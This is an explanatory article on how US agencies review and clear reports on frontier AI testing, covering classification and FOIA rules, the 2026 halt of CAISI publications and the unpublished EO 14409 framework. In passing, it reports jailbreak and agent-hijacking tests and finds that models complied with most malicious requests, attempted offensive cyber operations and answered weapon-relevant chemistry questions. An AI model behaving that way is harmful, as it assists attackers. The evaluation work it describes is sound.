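# How government agencies jointly review and clear information about frontier AI systems before publication

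## How a government document is reviewed and cleared by several agencies

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, at or near the highest capability then available. Governments test these systems for abilities that could help an attacker, such as finding flaws in software or explaining how to make a weapon. A report on those tests often contains information that belongs to several organizations. In the United States, the scores may come from a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). An intelligence agency may have shared a test method, the Energy Department may have contributed nuclear knowledge, and the developer may have explained in confidence how its product works internally. The report's authors may have to ask each of these organizations for permission before publishing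 it.

Clearance is the decision, after that review, that all or part of a document may be released. The agency that created or first classified a piece of information is its originator and normally decides whether to release it. An agency has an equity when another agency's document contains information in which it has a recognised interest, and this gives it a say in the release. The originator of classified information has something close to a veto. For most other information, an agency with an equity gives an opinion, which the agency holding the document must consider but can overrule.

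### Who may classify, and how markings spread

Most of the US rules on classified information are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, publishes the order on its website. The order still appears to be in force. On 18 September 2026, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that classification rests almost exclusively on executive order, and she linked the claim to the National Archives' page on 13526. No replacement was known by early October.

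Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with written delegated authority may make the initial decision to classify information. They must establish that the US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. The order therefore does not cover a developer's private findings about its own model until the government comes to own or control them. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. A test of what a model can do for a hacker could fit more than one of these categories.

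Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure. The size of that damage fixes the level:

| Level | Damage that disclosure could reasonably cause |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Officials with significant doubt about the classification level must choose the lower one, and those with significant doubt about whether to classify information at all must leave it unclassified. Nobody may classify information to hide a breach of the law or an administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security must stay unclassified. However, officials may classify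 a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the standard for classification. An evaluation report is such a compilation. A list of test tasks and a table of scores may each be harmless, but together they could show which kind of network a model can break into.

If a civilian tester who has no power to classify information produces a result that looks dangerous, the tester must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency that knows the subject and has the authority to classify it. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to do so.

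Far more often, though, a document becomes classified because its author used material that was already classified, which is called derivative classification. Anyone who extracts, paraphrases or summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new text, and needs no classifying authority to do so. If the sources have different declassification dates, the author uses the latest one and lists the sources. The author also marks which portions are classified and at what level, so that later reviewers can distinguish them from unclassified ones. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The Information Security Oversight Office stopped reporting government-wide totals after that year because the agencies' data were so poor.

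The order provides a way to limit the spread of markings. If only a small part of a document is classified, the author should, whenever practicable, move that part into a classified addendum (usually called a classified annex in reports to Congress) and leave the main text open. It is hard to say how often authors do this. Some officials who run the system are unhappy with its results. The Deputy Secretary of War wrote on 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, and he ordered a trial of AI-aided tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who hold original classification authority.

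### How information loses its classification

Every original classification is set to end on a specific date or after a specific event. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the classification lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the information's sensitivity requires it. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an exemption applies, such as the one for information that would assist in making weapons of mass destruction. Someone who wants to know what a current AI model can do needs the information sooner, which requires a decision to release it.

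The agency that originated the information decides whether to declassify it, and an agency that only holds a copy may not do so. The official who classified the information may declassify it, as may that official's successor or supervisor, or someone in the originating agency with written authority to declassify. The Director of National Intelligence may also declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities, after consulting the head of the agency concerned.

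The originator must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification. Information that still meets the standard normally stays classified, but Executive Order 13526 allows for "some exceptional cases" in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. The agency head or the senior official who runs the agency's classification programme decides these cases "as an exercise of discretion", weighing the public interest against the damage that disclosure might reasonably be expected to cause. The order lists no factors to weigh and gives nobody a right to have a court review the result, so people outside government cannot make an agency apply this balancing test.

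Officials with lawful access to classified information may challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retribution. Members of the public may request a mandatory declassification review of a document if they can describe it well enough for it to be found, but material that originates with the sitting President's staff or purely advisory White House bodies is exempt. Appeals in both cases go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, on which the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor each have a seat. The order ended the veto that the intelligence community had held since 2003 over the panel's declassification decisions, a change the Federation of American Scientists counted among the order's outstanding features. An agency head who loses before the panel can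 appeal to the President, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

Harper, at the Knight First Amendment Institute, writes that it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for declassification and for the CIA to overrule it. She blames the lack of objective standards for what counts as damage and proposes that Congress define them in statute.

An agency does not have to publish a paragraph just because a reviewer has declassified it. Another law may still permit or require the agency to withhold it, for instance because it contains a company's trade secret.

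### Unclassified information that agencies still control

Much government information is neither classified nor freely public. In 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13556 created a single system for this information, called controlled unclassified information, to replace labels such as "For Official Use Only" that agencies had each invented. The category covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The National Archives keeps the register of its types, which include proprietary business information and export-controlled technical data. Much of what a developer gives a government tester would fall into this category.

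The label governs who may see the document, how to store it, and how to send it. Under the 2010 order, the label itself has no bearing on decisions under disclosure laws, so an official who answers a request must still find a legal ground for withholding the information. Removing the label does not give permission to publish, either. In practice, the label slows release because whoever wants to release the document must first find out which rule the label is based on and which office can remove it.

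### Consultation, referral and coordination

The most detailed rules on asking other agencies about a document come from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires US agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. An agency that searches its files often finds records in which someone else has an interest. *Referrals, Consultations, and Coordination*, Department of Justice guidance last updated in July 2021, sets out three ways to handle them.

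| Procedure | Usual occasion | Who decides on release | Who answers the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An agency's own record contains information of interest to another body | The agency that received the request | The agency that received the request |
| Referral | The record originated with another agency | The originator | The originator |
| Coordination | Naming the originator would itself harm national security or somebody's privacy | The two agencies work it out together | The agency that received the request |

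A consultation can be as simple as a telephone call. For a longer review, the agency sends copies of the documents and the request. The department wants the agency to consult all interested agencies at the same time instead of one after another. Each agency must report every year how many consultations it has left unanswered and how long the ten oldest have waited.

In a referral, the agency that found the record hands the whole task to the originator. It first reviews the record for its own equities, then sends it to the originator with its recommendations and the original request. It also tells the requester where the record has gone and whom to contact there. The originator places the record in its queue by the date the first agency received the request, so the requester does not have to start again at the back of the queue.

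This openness would be a mistake when the originator's involvement is secret. If a civilian agency told a journalist that it had sent two pages of an AI evaluation to a particular intelligence service, it would reveal that the service had taken part. The civilian agency must therefore first ask whether the service can acknowledge its involvement. If not, the two agree on how to handle the pages, and the civilian agency replies in its own name. An Interior Department regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, rules out referral more broadly, whenever naming the other agency could harm any interest that a FOIA exemption protects. An agency may even refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, provided that the record's existence is itself classified.

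An agency may consult a company about a record but may not refer the record to it, because companies are not subject to FOIA. The same applies to the other bodies that the Department of Justice lists as not subject to FOIA, including Congress, the courts and state governments. When requested records arguably contain a company's confidential commercial information, the agency decides whether to release them, but Executive Order 12600 generally requires it to ask the company for its views first and to tell the requester that it is doing so.

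An agency has little choice between consultation and referral when a document contains another agency's classified information. Executive Order 13526 requires it to refer a requested document to the agency where the information originated, even if it wrote the rest of the document itself. This requirement is the legal basis for the veto. The agency that wrote the report can recommend release, but it cannot declassify another agency's paragraph.

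FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request. If a request goes to the wrong office, that office has ten days to route it to the right one before the 20 days begin, according to the Office of Government Information Services (2026), the federal FOIA ombudsman. The Act allows ten more working days in unusual circumstances, including when the agency needs to consult another agency with a substantial interest. Agencies often miss these deadlines, and the requester may then sue without first going through the agency's internal appeal.

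### When a referral becomes a refusal

The case that limits referral began in December 1978, when Fielding McGehee, a freelance journalist who had lost three relatives in the mass death at Jonestown, Guyana, asked the CIA for its records on the People's Temple, the sect that had lived there. The CIA gave him no substantive reply for almost two and a half years. After he sued, it disclosed that it had found 84 documents. It released 12 in full and 18 with substantial deletions, withheld 26, and sent the remaining 28 to the agencies they had come from, 27 to the State Department and one to the FBI. It did not review those 28, arguing that another agency's papers were not its own "agency records" under FOIA.

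In *McGehee v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1983), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court rejected that theory. Judge Harry Edwards pointed out that an agency could otherwise hide a document by sending it to another department, and both could then deny responsibility for it. An agency that receives a request for records in its possession must take responsibility for processing them.

The court allowed referral, subject to a two-step test. A referral system amounts to withholding if its net effect is to significantly impair the requester's ability to get the records or significantly increase the wait. The withholding is improper unless the agency can give a reasonable explanation, most likely that the originator's review improves the decision on exemptions. The longer the delay or the heavier the burden, the greater that improvement must be. Edwards sent the case back for evidence on both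 points.

Edwards also sketched a model procedure. An agency would refer a document only if the originator had shown an intent to keep control of it, through a marking on the page or the circumstances of the transfer. The agency would make the referral promptly and openly, without requiring the requester to file again. The court called this procedure an illustration and did not require agencies to follow it. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1983) acknowledged that the judges had "severely criticized" routine referral, and described the facts as particularly unfavourable to the government. The department's present guidance includes Edwards's protections against delay, such as notifying the requester and keeping the request's place in the queue. However, agencies should still ordinarily refer records to the agency that originated them, even if that agency never showed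 an intent to control them.

The rule therefore gives agencies considerable discretion. A court may well accept a slow referral if the agency has a plausible reason for it, but the requester must sue to find out.

### Before voluntary publication and after a request

All the deadlines and remedies of FOIA depend on somebody having asked for a record. When an agency plans to publish a report of its own accord, the same owners have the same interests, but the surrounding law is much thinner. The authors circulate a draft, other agencies comment, and classified passages need their originators' agreement. FOIA sets no date by which a reviewer must reply. If one never does, the agency can wait, cut the passage or drop the report, and the public may not learn that there was a draft. (Prepublication review, a similar-sounding term, usually refers to something else: the checking of manuscripts by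 present or former officials who have signed a secrecy agreement.)

Once someone requests a record, the agency must justify withholding any part of it. The agency must also release every part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, a duty called segregability. A court may inspect the withheld pages and may order a Vaughn index, a list in which the agency describes each withheld record and the exemption it claims. An agency can still classify information after receiving a request for it, but only if the information was never officially public. It must do so document by document, with the agency head, the deputy or the senior classification official taking part or directing the work.

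If the National Declassification Center, an office of the National Archives, refers a 25-year-old record to an agency and the agency gives no final answer within a year, the agency's equities in that record lapse and the information is open. Executive Order 13526 has no such provision for new reports.

### An invented example

Suppose a civilian institute in the Commerce Department has tested an unreleased model and wants to publish a forty-page report on it. Most of the report gives the institute's own results from coding and biology tests. Three pages describe a signals intelligence agency's method, classified Secret, for measuring how well a model breaks into defended networks. The Energy Department contributed one paragraph on what the model got right about nuclear weapon design. Two pages explain how the developer's safety filter works, which the developer regards as a trade secret.

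The institute can clear its own coding and biology scores without anyone's permission, unless they reveal something about another owner's material. The network test is a less simple case because, although the institute ran it and produced the score, a table matching each result to a named task would reveal part of the method. The signals agency therefore has an equity in the score. It might accept a sentence saying that the model did better than its predecessor but object to the table.

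The signals agency can refuse to release the three pages on method. The institute may ask the agency to declassify them, or ask the agency's head to weigh the public interest, but it has no vote on the outcome. If the agency refuses, the author moves the pages to a classified annex. If the agency does not want its part in the testing known, the author moves its name there too.

The nuclear paragraph is reviewed separately because such information can be secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and the order leaves its classification and declassification to that Act. The Energy Department makes the decision, and the appeals panel and public-interest test described above do not apply. The nuclear paragraph also goes into a protected annex.

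The developer has a strong position in a voluntary publication, although its formal position is the weakest of the four because it is not an agency and cannot classify information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the institute may have promised confidentiality in return for early access to the model. The institute will probably send the two pages to the developer and print whatever general description the developer sends back. The developer cannot use the same argument to keep an embarrassing coding score out of the report unless the access agreement gave it that right.

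The public version is then about thirty-four pages long and contains the coding and biology scores, one general sentence about networks, and a short account of the safety filter. The institute and the annex's owners decide whether it mentions that an annex exists.

Suppose instead that the institute shelves the report and a journalist requests it under FOIA. The institute has 20 working days to respond, or 30 if it cites the need to consult other agencies. It sends the method to the signals agency, without telling the journalist if that agency's role is secret, and the nuclear paragraph to the Energy Department. It also asks the developer about the filter. If the institute thinks the developer's claim is too broad, it can release those pages over the objection after giving notice, and the developer can go to court to stop the release. The journalist should receive much the same thirty-odd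 pages, this time with visible gaps and the exemption marked at each deletion, unless the marking would itself reveal a secret. If the signals agency holds its three pages for a year, the institute must still give the journalist the rest, and the journalist can cite *McGehee* to challenge the delay.

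## The halt to US government reports on AI model evaluations

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It tests models, often before their release, but cannot regulate them. CAISI published its reports on its own initiative, so officials could stop them without classifying anything or citing an exemption.

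### What the reports contained

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results "as appropriate". On 30 September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

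CAISI also tested how easily somebody could misuse the models. It used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Some of the benchmarks were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, which NIST's announcement did not name.

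A later, more technical report shows more clearly what is made public and what is kept private. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it.

| Subject | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks | The models' individual answers |
| Test tasks | Names and short descriptions of the benchmarks | The tasks in PortBench, CAISI's own software test, and in a semi-private reasoning test owned by the ARC Prize Foundation |
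| Method | The ranking formula, the computer chips used and the limits on how much text a model could process | A longer account of the method, which CAISI promised for the near future |
| Fields | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics | Jailbreaking and political censorship, which CAISI had covered in September 2025 |

To rank the models overall, CAISI gave each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities from the test results and put them on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high. CAISI concluded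 that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference between its results and CAISI's came from the choice of tests. CAISI found V4 Pro seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and 34 points behind on PortBench, whose tasks are unpublished. A developer can train a model on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, but not on tasks it has never seen. However, PortBench tests a different skill, rewriting tools in another programming language, so the wider gap does not prove that DeepSeek had trained on the public benchmark. CAISI was able to publish the PortBench score without revealing the tasks.

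These reports covered only a small part of CAISI's work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. A month later, NIST's list of CAISI news included only a handful of reports on named models. Those published after the renaming seem to have been about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. The public therefore knew little about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models even before the halt.

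### The TRAINS taskforce and the review of drafts

CAISI shares some of its testing with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor founded in late 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the taskforce would include experts from Commerce, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of ten national laboratories that joined (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. CAISI chairs the taskforce. In slides from March, NIST (2026) called CAISI a central hub for model testing within the government.

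These agencies know things about weapons and network intrusion that a civilian laboratory does not. They can also test in classified environments, which CAISI's agreements with developers support. In a 5 May announcement, NIST (2026) said that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing.

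The tests improve when agencies supply methods or write questions, but the results become harder to publish because each contributing agency gains an equity, or official interest, in the report.

Little is public about how NIST clears a CAISI draft. NIST has an editorial board that reviews technical papers by its staff, but no known published rule lists the agencies that must see a model evaluation or gives them a deadline. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a result is missing because it failed a security review, because someone disliked it, or because the test never covered it.

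### The instruction to stop

The first known removal came in May. On 5 May, NIST announced new agreements under which CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI before their release. The announcement later disappeared from NIST's website. Cybersecurity Dive added an editor's note to its story about the agreements saying that the agency had removed the press release, and the announcement was missing from NIST's list of CAISI news on 4 June.

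The reason for the removal is less certain than the removal itself. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down during work on an executive order. His article is also available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

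Ramkumar's main news was the wider halt. According to the same kind of source, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The only official he named was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who heads a White House office known as ONCD. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said Cairncross was doing excellent work and the whole administration was working closely together. In the remarks Ramkumar quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

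The account of who gave the instruction, and why, thus rests on unnamed officials. Later references to the halt add less support than their number suggests, since Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both cited the Journal when they wrote to the administration about it. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the administration had stopped the assessments, but it cited two sources of its own for a different claim, that CAISI was still testing models internally. No written instruction has come to light. A pause during the implementation of an order should eventually end, but no announcement of an end is known.

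Ramkumar's sources also described a struggle over who controls testing. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of models.

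### What still appeared after June

CAISI did not stop publishing in June. Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, seems to have been online by mid-July. The assessment included results on cyber benchmarks and on agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert a model that is carrying out a task for someone else. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

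On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, four days after the assessment was published.

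No public explanation of these exceptions is known. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have cleared the two reports individually. The Action Plan told CAISI to publish work on Chinese models, which would have given officials a reason to clear them. By November, the Associated Press was again reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

On 27 July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST had meanwhile launched a separate public project, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

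Another piece of CAISI's work reached the public through a company, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. On 28 October, Scale released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark and the first product of a research agreement it had made with the centre in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or somebody making a weapon. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy was the government's job.

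### Questions from Congress and a new place in the government

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The press release his office issued four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was blunter than the letter, which did not use the word "resume".

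On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified response "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They did not ask about CAISI's reports.

Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick directly about the halt. He requested the specific justifications for blocking the assessment reports and for removing the documents about the company agreements. He also asked whether CAISI would continue testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it no longer published such results, according to press reports. He set a deadline of 1 September, but no public reply is known.

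The censorship results were probably dropped before the June halt and for a different reason. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, still included them in late 2025. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro left them out, and CAISI published that on 1 May 2026, a month before Trump signed the executive order.

CAISI also lacked a settled leader during this period. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In the autumn, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". No new publication rule is known to have come with the change.

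A change in who CAISI reports to may matter more. Garance Burke reported in the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which she did not identify. She relied on two former government officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer her specific questions about the centre. If the account is right, officials close to the President could influence what CAISI publishes without any formal transfer of authority from the Commerce Department.

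By early December, there was no sign that regular publication had resumed. Democrats had by then won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described incoming committee chairs' promises to investigate AI companies and other technology matters. From January, those chairs will be able to use subpoenas to seek answers to questions like Khanna's.

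### The case for withholding results

Officials have said very little publicly to defend the halt. Ramkumar linked it to growing concern about national security after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks. An evaluation could help an attacker choose a model, or help a foreign government learn which defences an American model can break. Budd asked for publication but accepted part of this argument. He called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data that models learn from.

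The Defense Department gave a fuller version of the argument in a dispute over weapons testing reports. Its independent testing office took its annual reports off the public internet, although the law requires it to post them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official justified the removal by saying foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. This reasoning resembles the compilation rule in Executive Order 13526, except that AI does the compiling.

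The strength of this argument for withholding AI evaluations depends on the model and the test. The Kimi K3 assessment revealed that the model's safeguards would not stop an attacker, but anyone with access to K3 could find that out by asking it for help with an attack. One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, is also a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Withholding the assessment would have kept the warning from defenders without hindering attackers much. The argument is much stronger for an unreleased American model that CAISI has tested with its safeguards removed, or for a method that came from the NSA. Even in those cases, a classified annex would usually be enough, unless the overall score itself had to stay secret.

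### The case for publishing them

Budd argued mainly that published findings are useful. He wrote that they help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna was also concerned about China, but he worried more about the government, which he thought could not properly assess the risk of propaganda without such findings.

When CAISI announced its agreements in May, Devin Lynch, a former director at ONCD, wrote that it would need to define and publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". A low score is reassuring only if the test resembles a real threat. The K3 assessment met this demand fairly well, because the two institutes disclosed that their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Readers could therefore see that success there did not prove K3 could break into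 a well-guarded company.

Other critics were more concerned about independence. Burke reported fears that officials would alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Burke she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, said that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He thought the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

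The companies have begun to hire outside evaluators, but this does not answer the objection, because a developer can limit an evaluator's access or stop working with it. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role was left for government testing if companies also chose their own examiners. Some people whom Burke did not name saw an advantage in the new arrangement, because closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

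Politics affected CAISI's work even when it published its results. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI had tested a rival country's models on the President's instructions, and the results suited Lutnick. Seven months later it reported, less conveniently, that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also said it had chosen its benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The scores, prices and most of the method were public, so readers could check much of this without trusting Lutnick or DeepSeek.

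## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

The halt to CAISI's reports came while the administration was putting Executive Order 14409 into effect. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 to give the government an early look at AI models that could help hackers. The government has since withheld from the public a classified test of what a model can do and a set of procedural rules, the "voluntary framework". An official called the framework unclassified, but the White House still did not publish it.

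### What the order requires

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, they also had to work with AI developers to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit such models.

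| Task | Who carries it out | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science and technology assistant, and NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
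| Select trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

NIST helps with the design, but the NSA Director is not required to consult it about covered models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST.

The order's phrase "such a determination" leaves some doubt about what the Director decides, since it could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model exceeds it. Another law firm, Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), took it to mean designating models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Director has both powers.

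A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that may use the model before its general release. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public must then wait. Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* reports that Trump had nearly signed a version with a 90-day review in May, but withdrew it over worries that American companies would lose ground to China.

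This part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who disagreed with a designation could not rely on the order in court.

### What the order makes secret

The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. Agencies are to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the agencies decide who sees what. It is less clear whether the threshold is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* described it as classified, and it is closely tied to the classified process, but the order does not separately require agencies to keep it secret.

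The order does not classify the voluntary framework, the criteria for trusted partners or the names of participating companies, and it does not require anyone to publish them. Officials could therefore leave the framework unpublished, which was easier than classifying it because only classification has to meet the conditions in Executive Order 13526.

### From the draft to the White House meeting

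ONCD sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The companies wanted to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a product) during model development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. If so, three of the companies most likely to undergo the review helped write at least one of its terms.

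On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, and added that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The White House held staff-level meetings with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google also attended. The same day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three sources who said the administration did not plan to publish the document and would share the details only with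 companies in the process.

Accounts differ on how finished the framework was. Forlini called it a current draft and could not determine whether it was final. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreement.

### What the framework reportedly contains

*Inside Trump's AI framework*, an Axios article citing people briefed on the meetings, gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one that the developer does not let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

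Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Several administration officials would take part in the review, rather than a single office. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they have been released.

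Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, but did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would considerably burden a company that uses its unreleased models for daily work. However, the order requires protection against insider risks when the government has access, so the limit may apply to government staff.

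All of this comes from unnamed people who had seen or heard about the document. Their accounts agree that it excludes open models and leaves some terms undefined, but nobody outside the process can check the exact wording.

### Should the test questions be secret?

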